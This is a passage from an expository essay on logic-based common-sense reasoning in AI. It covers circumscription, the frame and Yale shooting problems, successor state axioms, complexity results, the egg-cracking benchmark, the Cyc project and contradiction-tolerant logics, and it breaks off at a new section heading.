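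Penguins are harder to handle if we replace the strict rule that they don't fly with a default that they normally don't, while keeping the fact that penguins are birds. As with Nixon, there are then two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he doesn't. Everyone agrees that the penguin rule should take priority because it is about a narrower class, but nothing in Reiter's definition favors narrower rules. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed a formal test for preferring the more specific answer. Another remedy is to write the exception into the rule for birds, by making its justification "x flies and is not a penguin", but then whoever writes the rule still has to think of penguins. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues wrote that arguably nobody yet knew how to fully represent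 "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly".

### Minimizing what is abnormal

McCarthy kept the ordinary sentences of first-order logic and changed which interpretations count. In this approach, which he called circumscription, the rule for birds includes a predicate ab, for "abnormal":

- bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

In classical logic, this rule and bird(Tweety) do not entail that Tweety flies, because he may be abnormal. A model of the premises is an interpretation that makes them all true. Classical entailment requires a conclusion to be true in every model, but circumscription requires it to be true only in the minimal models, where as little as possible is abnormal. A model is minimal if we can't get another model by making some of its abnormal things normal while adding no new abnormal ones. A model in which Tweety is abnormal and can't fly isn't minimal, because we can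 make him normal and let him fly. So Tweety flies in every minimal model. If we add the premises that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal, he is abnormal in every model, and it no longer follows that he flies.

McCarthy's 1980 definition compared only models that agree on every other predicate. That is too strict for the Tweety example, because the two models disagree about whether he flies. In later versions, whoever writes the axioms chooses which predicates may vary between the models. McCarthy later also attached each abnormality to an aspect of a thing, so that a bird abnormal in its flying would not automatically be abnormal in its diet.

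For actions, McCarthy proposed writing that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and minimizing the things that prevent it. This also answers the dunce, because the minimal models include a bridge or a problem with the boat only if the puzzle and our general knowledge require one. The language must then treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist. McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike this, and challenged them to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without it. *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy 2001) applies the method to a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow. Circumscription lets us conclude that the plan gets the traveler to Moscow. If we add that he loses his ticket, we can no longer show that the plan works, even though the earlier premises haven't changed.

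McCarthy rejected the objection that probabilities would handle exceptions better because a bridge or a sea monster is merely unlikely. He replied that it makes little sense to assign a probability to the whole situation with its missionaries and cannibals. He also argued that people think of the normal case before the sea monster occurs to them, and so before they have a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This second argument is about where reasoning starts, so it leaves room for probabilities once someone has raised a possibility.

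McCarthy held that circumscription can serve as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the text and common sense require, but that it gives only a conjecture to a person standing on a real riverbank. The conjecture is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account, so circumscription presupposes a solution to the relevance problem.

Circumscription also doesn't always give a single answer. In one of McCarthy's examples, we know only that A or B is a block. If we minimize the set of blocks, we can conclude that there is exactly one, but not which one it is. Leaving that open is reasonable here, as it is in the Nixon example, but not in every case.

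### What an action leaves alone

To reason about change, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the situation calculus in 1969. It treats actions and situations as things that the language can name. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fact that can change has a situation as its last argument, and Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, call such facts fluents. For example, loaded(s) means that a certain gun is loaded in s. A story is then a nest of actions:

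- do(shoot, do(wait, do(load, S0)))

This is the situation after someone loads the gun, waits and shoots.

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what actions don't change, since describing what they do change is fairly easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One axiom gives the effect of painting on color, and another gives the effect of moving on position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, it follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither axiom rules out that moving it changes its color. The obvious solution is to add frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position.

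The number of frame axioms grows quickly as actions and fluents are added. A simple example with a gun and a person has three actions (load, wait and shoot) and two fluents (loaded and alive). It needs two effect axioms: loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun at the person makes the person not alive. Waiting needs four frame axioms, because a loaded gun stays loaded, an unloaded gun stays unloaded, a living person stays alive, and a dead one stays dead. Shooting also needs four, if we suppose that firing does not empty the gun, but a living person stays alive only if the gun was unloaded. Loading needs two, because a living person stays alive and a dead one stays dead. That makes ten frame axioms for two effects. Brachman and Levesque give 2 × A × F as the approximate number for A actions and F fluents, so a modest model of a household, with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents,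 would need about 200,000.

One general default could replace them all. To state it we have to talk about fluents in general, so we write holds(loaded, s) for loaded(s):

- holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

If fact f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. McCarthy called this the common-sense law of inertia. If we minimize the abnormalities, every fact should persist unless some axiom requires it to change. We could still add an axiom later that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its color.

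### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, tested whether this works. McDermott had helped to invent one of the nonmonotonic logics in question. They complained that logicians had studied the technical properties of these logics, that people with practical problems had used defaults by intuition, and that hardly anyone had checked whether the logics gave the results people intended. Their test case has four axioms, which I give here with "not alive" for their "dead":

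1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, do(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, do(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

In words, the person is alive at the start, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun kills the person (an abnormal event as far as being alive goes), and everything else persists unless it is abnormal. Then the gun is loaded, some time passes, and the gun goes off:

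- S1 = do(load, S0)
- S2 = do(wait, S1)
- S3 = do(shoot, S2)

Everyone expects the person to be dead in S3. Without minimization, the axioms entail that the person is alive in S0 and the gun is loaded in S1, but they entail nothing about S2 or S3. So we look for the models that minimize ab.

We can build such a model by working forward in time. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal for the person, so we assume it isn't, and the person is alive in S1. Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal either, so in S2 the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, the shot then kills the person, which is the model's only abnormality.

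We can build another by working backward. We start with the shot and assume it is not abnormal for the person. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded in S2, because shooting a loaded gun is always abnormal for the person. But the gun was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 waiting must have been abnormal for the gun. If we assume everything else is normal, the person is alive throughout.

| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Only abnormality |
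|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | waiting unloads the gun |

Both models are minimal. Every model of the story has at least one abnormality, because if the gun is still loaded in S2, the shot is abnormal, and if it isn't, the wait is. These two models have exactly one abnormality each, so counting abnormalities can't favor the intended model. Comparing the sets of abnormalities can't either, since neither set contains the other. We can therefore conclude only that the person in S3 is "alive or dead".

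Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in McDermott's own logic and in default logic, where they appear as two extensions. The result surprised them because the example, unlike the Nixon diamond, has no two rules that support opposite conclusions. Its only default is that things are normal, and the conflict arises because assuming that one event is normal can let us deduce that another is not. People also have a firm view of the right answer in this example, which they don't have for the Nixon diamond.

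McCarthy (1986) conceded in a message to them that circumscription does what it should in the Nixon example but not in some other cases. He wrote that it wasn't clear whether to change the circumscription, the axioms or both.

People seem to reach the intended answer by making their assumptions in order of time, so that anything abnormal happens as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic on this idea, and Vladimir Lifschitz designed a form of circumscription in which the user can choose to minimize earlier abnormalities first. Hanks and McDermott objected that circumscription had been attractive because one simple principle was supposed to work for every subject. If somebody must first find the right conclusions and then design the minimization to produce them, the logic only restates what that person has already worked out. They added that delaying abnormalities isn't always right. If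 several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded.

The car has the same difficulty. Thielscher imagines someone who puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. In one minimal model, the potato goes in and the engine won't start. In another, the person is unable to put the potato in for some unexplained reason (perhaps it is too heavy), and the engine starts. Each model has one failed action, and simple minimization doesn't take causes into account, so it can't choose between them. We prefer the first because we know why the engine failed. Thielscher therefore treats "this action is impossible" as a fluent. It is false by default at the start, but later actions can make it true, and otherwise it persists like any other fact.

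### Successor state axioms

A different solution, which needs no defaults, is to write a complete account of what can change each fluent. Reiter (1991) called it "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the subtitle of *The frame problem in the situation calculus*.

Brachman and Levesque derive the axiom in stages. Take a fluent F. First collect all the effect axioms that make F true into one condition, Makes(a, s), which is true when doing a in s makes F true. Do the same with the axioms that make F false, and call that condition Breaks(a, s). So far we know only that these conditions are sufficient for a change. Now assume that they are also necessary:

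- ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → Makes(a, s)
- F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → Breaks(a, s)

If a condition F was false before action a and is true after it, then a must be one of the listed ways to make F true. Similarly, if F changes from true to false, a must be one of the listed ways to make it false. In an example from *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, if a robot stops holding an object between one situation and the next, it must have put that object down. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987.

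These two assumptions are frame axioms in disguise, because they entail that F stays as it is whenever the action is not on the relevant list. Provided that no action makes F both true and false at once, we can combine them with the effect axioms into a single sentence, the successor state axiom (↔ stands for "if and only if"):

- F(do(a, s)) ↔ Makes(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬Breaks(a, s))

F is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was true already and the action does not make it false. If F is about particular objects, it takes them as further arguments.

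For the gun and the person, this gives:

- loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
- alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

No action in Hanks and McDermott's story unloads the gun, so the first axiom has no Breaks condition. To make firing empty the gun, we replace loaded(s) on the right with loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot. The second axiom has no Makes condition because none of the three actions brings anyone to life.

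We also need the premise that load, wait and shoot are three different actions. The outcome of the story then follows by ordinary deduction. The gun is loaded in S1 because the action was load, and the person is still alive because loading is not shooting. Waiting is not shooting either, so in S2 the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. The next action is shoot, and the gun is loaded, so the person is not alive in S3. The axioms rule out the unintended model because the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which violates the axiom for loaded.

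Two axioms have replaced two effect axioms and ten frame axioms. In a larger domain we need one successor state axiom for each fluent, one axiom for each action that gives the conditions under which it is possible, and premises stating that the actions are distinct. The successor state axioms stay short if few actions affect each fluent. Brachman and Levesque's example is the fluent "broken". An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Talking on the phone doesn't appear in the axiom, so it follows that a phone call neither breaks nor repairs anything.

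### What the solution takes for granted

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". That is fair for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, but successor state axioms depend on someone first drawing up a fixed list of the actions and effects that matter.

Suppose we look at the gun after the wait and find it empty, because a friend has quietly taken the bullets out. If we add ¬loaded(S2) to the successor state axioms, we get a contradiction, because they still entail loaded(S2). To repair this, we must add an unloading action, rewrite the axiom for loaded to mention it, and add the friend's action to the story. With circumscription, the same observation causes no contradiction. It rules out the intended model, and we conclude that something odd happened during the wait and that the person survives. So the successor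 state axioms give the right prediction but can't accommodate the unexpected observation, while the simple inertia default can accommodate it but doesn't give the right prediction. Using "if and only if" in an axiom also gives up part of McCarthy's aim of correcting a program just by adding sentences, because we have to replace the axiom when we discover a new cause.

The method also works only for actions with definite effects. An axiom that tossing a coin gives heads or tails doesn't fit the form, because it doesn't state which of the two fluents becomes true. The basic situation calculus has one agent, one action at a time, and no events that the agent doesn't cause, such as a theft or a storm. Researchers have since extended it to lift many of these restrictions.

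The axioms must also cover the indirect effects of actions. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and the spoon in the cup comes along. The axiom for the spoon's position has to mention moving the cup, or the axioms will imply that the spoon is still in the cupboard. Whoever writes the axioms must either foresee such cases or state general laws about containers and derive the effects from those.

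The qualification problem also returns. Brachman and Levesque write that a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. The "only if" is harmless, but the "if" fails when someone has glued the object to the floor. The axioms for effects depend on the same kind of closed list. People can draw up such a list for a warehouse or a game, where they control what is there, but for an ordinary street or kitchen they have to guess. A safety proof that uses such axioms then depends on that guess being right.

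Even the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay the same, depends on how we describe them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. A logic can handle this with one axiom that defines fridgeons in terms of the refrigerator. But the law of inertia is true only if we choose sensible predicates, and the logic does not determine which ones are sensible.

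Thielscher (1999) argues in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor state axioms solve the frame problem for representation but not for inference. To find out whether a cup is still on the table after a thousand unrelated actions, a program that works through the axiom directly must apply it a thousand times. Many practical programs avoid this by changing only the database entries that an action affects and leaving the rest alone, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast, but the program may fail to record that moving a cup also moves the spoon in it.

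### The cost of checking for exceptions

Default reasoning is generally harder for a computer than strict deduction, even though people jump to conclusions partly to save effort.

Georg Gottlob's *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics* (1992) measured how hard credulous reasoning is in propositional default logic, which has no quantifiers and builds its sentences from a finite stock of simple ones, such as "the car starts". Credulous reasoning means deciding whether a sentence belongs to at least one extension of a given set of facts and defaults. Gottlob proved that this task is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by computational difficulty.

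A typical problem on the first level is a large sudoku. Solving it may take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. On the second level, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a first-level problem. Similarly, a chess player looking for a move that wins against every possible reply has to go through all the replies before accepting the move. In default logic, a proposed solution is a choice of defaults to apply, and 30 defaults already give more than a billion possible combinations. To check a choice, a program must establish that the prerequisites follow and that the justifications are consistent with everything else, and each of these is a hard problem.

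"Complete" means that credulous reasoning is on the second level and is at least as hard as anything else there. Strict deduction in propositional logic is only as hard as the first level. The levels are widely believed, but not proven, to differ, so we should not expect a fast method that works for all sets of defaults, even with a device that instantly answered every question of strict deduction. Skeptical reasoning is equally hard.

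These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Programmers also use restricted languages, such as answer set programming, which solves problems by stating rules with exceptions. According to Delgrande and colleagues, its basic form is a fragment of default logic. Deciding whether a basic program has a solution is a first-level problem, and current software solves many large instances.

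Quantifiers make default logic even harder to compute. First-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one for any conclusion that follows. Reiter showed that first-order default logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program is guaranteed to confirm that a sentence belongs to an extension whenever it does.

The reason is that the justification requires us to know that ¬flies(Tweety) does not follow from our other beliefs before we conclude that Tweety flies. A proof would show that it does follow, but an unsuccessful search cannot show that no proof exists, since the next step might produce one. Reiter's proof method for normal defaults includes this consistency test, so although the method is complete in theory, no program can always carry it out.

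In practice, a program can spend a limited time searching for exceptions and apply the default if it finds none. Like people, it will sometimes be wrong. It will make fewer mistakes if it spends that time checking facts that could matter, such as the state of the car's battery, rather than irrelevant ones, such as the car's color.

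## How much everyday knowledge has been written in logic, and with what result?

Everyday knowledge covers far more than the story of the loaded gun, which needs four axioms. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, proposed that researchers write down a large part of what people know about the physical world, including objects, space, movement and liquids. He called the subject naive physics because it covers what people know without having studied mechanics, such as what happens when tea spills.

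Hayes proposed what McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, describes as an all-out effort to formalize commonsense knowledge in first-order logic. Hayes wanted researchers to set computer programs aside at first. Because interpretations already fix what a sentence means, people could argue about whether the axioms for liquids were right before anyone decided how a program would use them. A small community took up the idea. *Commonsense Metaphysics and Lexical Semantics*, by Hobbs, Croft and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, gives axioms for very general notions such as granularity (how finely we divide things up). These axioms were meant to let a program understand texts about mechanical devices and their failures.

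### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott had belonged to this community. Reichgelt (1987) lists him among the logicists, along with Hayes and McCarthy. By 1987 he thought that the community had made little progress, that this was no accident, and that it would be very hard to do much better.

McDermott argued that without a program to run, the only way to tell whether a set of axioms is good enough is to check whether the expected conclusions follow from it. That test is fair only if a large part of everyday thinking is deduction, or close to it, and he had come to believe that it isn't.

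Suppose a householder finds the kitchen floor wet. From some axioms about water, we can deduce that a leaking pipe will wet the floor. But the householder has to reason from the wet floor to the leak, and that conclusion doesn't follow, because somebody may have spilled a bucket. If we add an axiom that only leaks and spills make kitchen floors wet, "a leak or a spill" follows, but the householder still has to decide which is more likely before calling a plumber. Deduction also falls short in planning, as the airport problem showed. Nonmonotonic logic had seemed to extend deduction to such cases, but McDermott and Hanks had just found that it gave the wrong answer about the gun.

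The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with replies, and several of the critics thought he had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him but objected to his regret at giving up the attractions of the logicist method. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, wrote that McDermott was too reasonable to be a typical disillusioned believer, and asked what "logicism" was supposed to mean. Hewitt (1986), in a draft reply titled *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called the critique valuable but somewhat superficial.

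McCarthy had his own doubts about Hayes's project. Hayes described events as pieces of space and time, such as the region a stream of tea occupies while someone pours it. In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy wrote that building everything on these "space time tubes" made most commonsense reasoning about physics needlessly cumbersome. He admitted it wasn't obvious what general framework should replace them.

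McDermott's argument is strong against the idea that thinking is mostly deduction. It is weaker against the idea of storing knowledge as sentences, since a program can also use stored sentences to guess at explanations and weigh them against each other. His point about testing still applies, because we can't tell from a list of axioms on paper what a program could do with them.

### Cracking an egg

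In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan complained that most logicians in AI invented new logics and studied their properties but made little effort to show that anyone could use them to write down common sense. By then, researchers had begun to set each other harder exercises. Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page* collects these exercises and explains that toy problems can gloss over the more interesting difficulties.

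Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, contributed a problem about cracking an egg. In the version in *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001), a cook hits a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, cracking the shell in half, then holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart. A solution must derive that the contents end up in the bowl and the shell in the cook's fingers. It should also handle variants in which the cook hits the egg very slowly or very fast, the bowl is made of paper or is upside down, or the egg is hard-boiled.

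Vladimir Lifschitz (1998), Leora Morgenstern (2001) and Shanahan (2004) each published an axiomatization in a logic of action. Shanahan chose the event calculus, which is organized around a timeline instead of nested actions. It has predicates for which events happen when, which facts each event starts or ends, and which facts hold at a given time. Under one general axiom, a fact holds from the time an event starts it until another event ends it. Circumscription then rules out unstated events and effects.

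A much simplified version of the egg theory (not Shanahan's own) could have two rules:

- holds(whole(x), t) → starts(hit(x, b), cracked(x), t)
- holds(cracked(x), t) ∧ holds(over(x, b), t) → starts(open(x), in(contents(x), b), t)

In words, hitting a whole egg x against b cracks it, and opening a cracked egg over b puts its contents in b. Suppose the egg is whole at first, and the cook hits it against the bowl at time 1 and opens it over the bowl at time 2. The egg cracks at time 1 by the first rule, and nothing repairs it, so it is still cracked at time 2. Its contents are then in the bowl at time 3 by the second rule.

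These rules give wrong predictions for the variants. The first predicts that an egg will crack against a paper bowl. The second predicts that a hard-boiled egg will drop out of its shell, and that the contents of a raw one will land inside an upside-down bowl. Adding the conditions that b is rigid and the right way up and that x is raw would only stop the wrong predictions. To predict that the paper bends, or that the white and yolk run down the outside of an upturned bowl, the theory needs axioms about stiffness, liquids and the shapes of containers. A serious treatment is long because it derives the cracking and falling from such general axioms. Morgenstern's abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, describes her axiomatization as "mid-sized", meaning larger than the Yale shooting problem and much smaller than Cyc, the giant database described below. She chose this size so that parts of the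 theory could be reused for other problems.

### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy had complained since the 1970s that a small addition to the idea behind a program often means rewriting the whole program. Akman (1995), in *Formalizing Common Sense*, a review of McCarthy's collected papers, reports a second complaint, that nobody knew how to build a commonsense database that any program could use. McCarthy later called the property he wanted elaboration tolerance. A formalization has it to the extent that people can easily change the formalization to take account of new facts or circumstances, ideally just by adding sentences.

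The egg rules above are not elaboration tolerant, because the paper bowl forces us to rewrite the first one. Defaults help with this. If that rule had included the condition ¬ab(x, b), "nothing is abnormal about hitting x against b", we could have left it alone and added one sentence:

- paper(b) → ab(x, b)

The program would then stop predicting a crack, although it would still have no idea what happens to the paper.

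Elaboration tolerance also depends on how general the axioms are. Davis wrote a theory of carrying objects in an open box, and reports that much of its knowledge can be reused for the same kind of inference about boxes with lids, boxes with small holes, and trays. This is what Hayes had hoped for, at least for rigid objects that people carry. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers*, a supplement to a 2013 paper by Davis, Gary Marcus and Chen, presents a later, less finished theory. It warns that its axioms have "far outrun" the worked examples and don't amount to a complete theory of containers.

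The variants of the egg problem are a weaker test than they look, because they have been on a public list for years and an author can write the axioms with paper bowls in mind. Cooks also meet variants that nobody has listed, so a stricter test would include some that the author had never seen.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, tried to write down common sense on a much larger scale in the Cyc project, which he started in 1984 and led until he died in 2023. Lenat (1995) explains that a program can learn only at the edge of what it already knows, so one that knows nothing about daily life can't learn much by reading. To translate "Mary poured the water into her teacup" into Japanese, for example, a program has to know whether the water is hot, because Japanese has different words for hot and cold water. Lenat's solution was to give Cyc about a million handwritten axioms, after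 which it was supposed to learn by reading.

The staff began with encyclopedia articles but soon realized they needed the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. They filled walls with notes on what a reader must know to understand two sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." The reader has to know about death and war, and that a person may be sad when an enemy dies.

Cyc contained 15 million rules, according to WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). An obituary quoted in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* reports more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives totals of about 30 million assertions and $200 million spent.

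The 30 million assertions can't all be handwritten pieces of common sense. Over 2,000 person-years, they work out to 15,000 a year for each person, or about 60 every working day. Lenat's team had estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write and test, which is six a day. Many of the assertions must therefore have been quicker to produce, for instance because they came from existing data or from a client's written business rules.

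A count of rules can also understate how much knowledge they cover. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that one rule about a taxonomy can replace about 100 million sentences such as "no dog is an oak", one for each pair among 10,000 kinds of living things. If the kinds are arranged in a tree, the rule is that two kinds have no members in common unless one is above the other.

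### Over a thousand reasoners

Cyc's language is more expressive than first-order logic. Lenat and Marcus use two English sentences to explain why this sort of precision matters, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". They look alike, but all Swedes share a king and don't share a mother:

- ∃x ∀y (swede(y) → king(x, y))
- ∀y (swede(y) → ∃x mother(x, y))

First-order logic can express this difference by the order of its quantifiers. Many commercial systems can't, because they use knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between pairs of things. Cyc's language extends first-order logic to also express what people believe, hope and fear about each other's beliefs.

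The disadvantage of a language that can express anything we can say in English is that a general inference engine runs "much too slowly", according to Lenat and Marcus. The Cyc team therefore stored each assertion in several forms and wrote special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of inference. For example, a reasoner that handles only categories can find out whether a dog is an animal by following links from "dog" to broader categories, without searching for a proof. Brachman and Levesque report in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that Cyc had more than 1,100 of these reasoners by 2019. This supports McDermott's point about programs, since much of what Cyc can do depends on code that people wrote for particular kinds of question.

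### Microtheories

A database with thousands of person-years of contributions will contain contradictions. For example, it might include both the statement that Dracula is a vampire, which is true in the novel, and the statement that there are no vampires. In classical logic, those two statements together would entail every sentence in the language.

Cyc avoids this by dividing its assertions into microtheories. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), which describes another system that uses them, defines a microtheory as a bundle of assertions that are consistent with each other and belong in the same reasoning context. Two incompatible models in physics can sit in two microtheories, and a program can query either one. The staff require each microtheory to be free of contradictions between its exceptionless assertions, but they don't require this of Cyc as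 a whole. (Defaults may conflict, because Cyc can weigh the arguments for and against a conclusion.)

Microtheories form a hierarchy, and each one inherits everything in the more general ones above it, so a microtheory about kitchens doesn't need its own axiom that objects fall. Inheritance also spreads mistakes, so people have to limit the general microtheories to what is true in every microtheory below. Dividing knowledge into microtheories also saves time, because a program that answers a question about kitchens can ignore the microtheories about vampires and mortgages. This partly answers Bar-Hillel's question about how to find the relevant facts, but only if something has first picked the right microtheory.

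### Who chooses the context?

McCarthy proposed a formal notation for the same idea. He wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". The name Holmes, for example, means different people in different contexts:

- ist(SherlockHolmesStories, detective(Holmes))
- ist(USLegalHistory, judge(Holmes))

The second Holmes is Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Supreme Court justice. The two sentences don't conflict, and a program can hold both. McCarthy treats contexts as things that sentences can be about, so we can write axioms relating them. Akman describes specialize-time(t, c), which is the context c restricted to the time t, and assuming(p, c), which is like c with p as an added assumption. With further axioms, a program can carry a sentence from one context into another, such as from a general context into one restricted to 1890.

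An assertion of the form ist(c, p) is itself made in some outer context, c₀. We can write that down too, as ist(c₀, ist(c, p)), but this new assertion is also made in a context, and so on without end. This is the same as Dreyfus's regress in choosing a frame, and a program can escape it in the same way, by starting in some context without a sentence that specifies it.

In practice, a person usually chooses the context. Whoever adds a fact to Cyc decides which microtheory it belongs in. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one. For each question, either the user names a context or the software sets up a temporary one. Brachman and Levesque compare systems of this kind to calculators for facts. When Lenat showed Cyc reasoning about *Romeo and Juliet*, he supplied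 the question and limited what Cyc was to do with it. Brachman and Levesque think common sense includes noticing that something odd has happened and applying the right knowledge in time, and that nobody had built a system that did this generally.

### Logics that tolerate contradictions

Microtheories keep known conflicts apart, but they don't help with a hidden contradiction inside one microtheory. Contradiction-tolerant logics are meant for that case. Each blocks a step in the proof that led from "container a is sterile" and "container a is not sterile" to "container a is sterile or Q", and then to Q, where Q is any sentence.

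Graham Priest's logic of paradox allows a sentence to be both true and false. If "a is sterile" is both, then "a is sterile or Q" and "a is not sterile" are both true, but Q may be false and not true. The last step of the proof, which infers Q from those two sentences, therefore fails. This is a serious drawback, because people use that step all the time. For example, if my keys are in my coat or my bag, and they aren't in my coat, I look in my bag.

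The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who worked on the problem in 1948, treated a body of information as a discussion among several people. Each speaker is consistent, and a sentence is accepted if some speaker asserts it, but we can't combine sentences from different speakers. So no argument can use both the inspector's "not sterile" and the cook's "sterile". This resembles microtheories, and it gives up much of what McCarthy valued in logic, its ability to combine facts from different sources.

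Carl Hewitt's Direct Logic keeps the inference about the keys, so it has to block the earlier step, from "sterile" to "sterile or Q". Hewitt (2008), in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*, argues that large software systems are always inconsistent and that nobody can remove all the inconsistencies. His example is the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* that an airman is crazy if he flies more missions and sane if he doesn't, but has to fly if he is sane. Hewitt's axioms entail that Yossarian, the main character, both flies and doesn't fly, and in classical logic they therefore also entail that the moon flies an aircraft.

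The moon's flight doesn't depend on the contradiction about Yossarian, however. It follows from three of the axioms:

1. Whoever is sane is obligated to fly.
2. Whoever is not obligated to fly, and doesn't fly, is sane.
3. The moon is not obligated to fly.

By 1 and 3, the moon is not sane. If it didn't fly, then by 2 and 3 it would be sane. So the moon flies. The three axioms are consistent, but the second was meant for airmen and applies to everything. Hewitt states that Direct Logic avoids the conclusion, but it isn't clear how, because the argument appears to need only steps that he lists as valid in it. In any case, a logic that tolerates contradictions doesn't correct a false axiom or determine whether to use the container.

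### Uses and missing tests

Cyc has had paying customers. WIRED reported that Goldman Sachs had used it to monitor its computer systems. WIRED also reported that a document leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the US National Security Agency had used Cyc to look for terrorist threats in communications data. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work on finding patients for medical studies and spotting possible insider trading.

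Cyc's customers are some evidence that it is useful, but they don't show that its common sense is the reason. Liu argues that the known commercial uses involve ordinary methods for expert systems and for combining databases, which larger companies also sell. Outside researchers have had little chance to check. Cyc's inference code is proprietary, and the company withdrew the free version in 2017. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a 2015 complaint by Davis and Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and what it can do. They added that even if Cyc turned out to be useless, other researchers could stop worrying about duplicating its work.

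The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), written for a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, called Cyc impressive but concluded that it had not become a generally useful commonsense service. It gave two practical reasons: questions in ordinary English never quite match Cyc's precise concepts, and developers have to adapt its general categories to each application.

Liu is harsher and concludes that the project failed. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn by itself, first for the mid-1990s and later for the 2000s, but it never did. Lenat's own goal of a self-educating machine is the right standard for judging whether Cyc failed. By a more modest standard, Marcus thought that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a magnificent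 experiment, though he had never managed to use it himself.

### How much is covered?

Nobody knows what fraction of common sense Cyc's 30 million assertions represent, because nobody knows the total. Around 1990 Lenat's team counted a million assertions as 0.1 percent of common sense, which implies a total of a billion. In 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to match a typical person at 100 million assertions. Cyc now has 3 percent of what it needs by the first estimate and 30 percent by the second. By either estimate, the assertions that a particular task requires may be among those still missing.

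Smaller theories are easier to judge, because anyone can read their axioms and check what follows. Researchers have written detailed ones for carrying boxes, cracking eggs and a few other activities. But these theories don't form a shared body of knowledge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which proposes a successor to Cyc, reports that developers still build such knowledge separately for each project. It adds that the commercially successful knowledge graphs, such as Google's, mostly record relationships among real-world entities and avoid everyday common sense. It also says that language models contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, but mostly in implicit form.

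## Can a logic derive what ought to be done?

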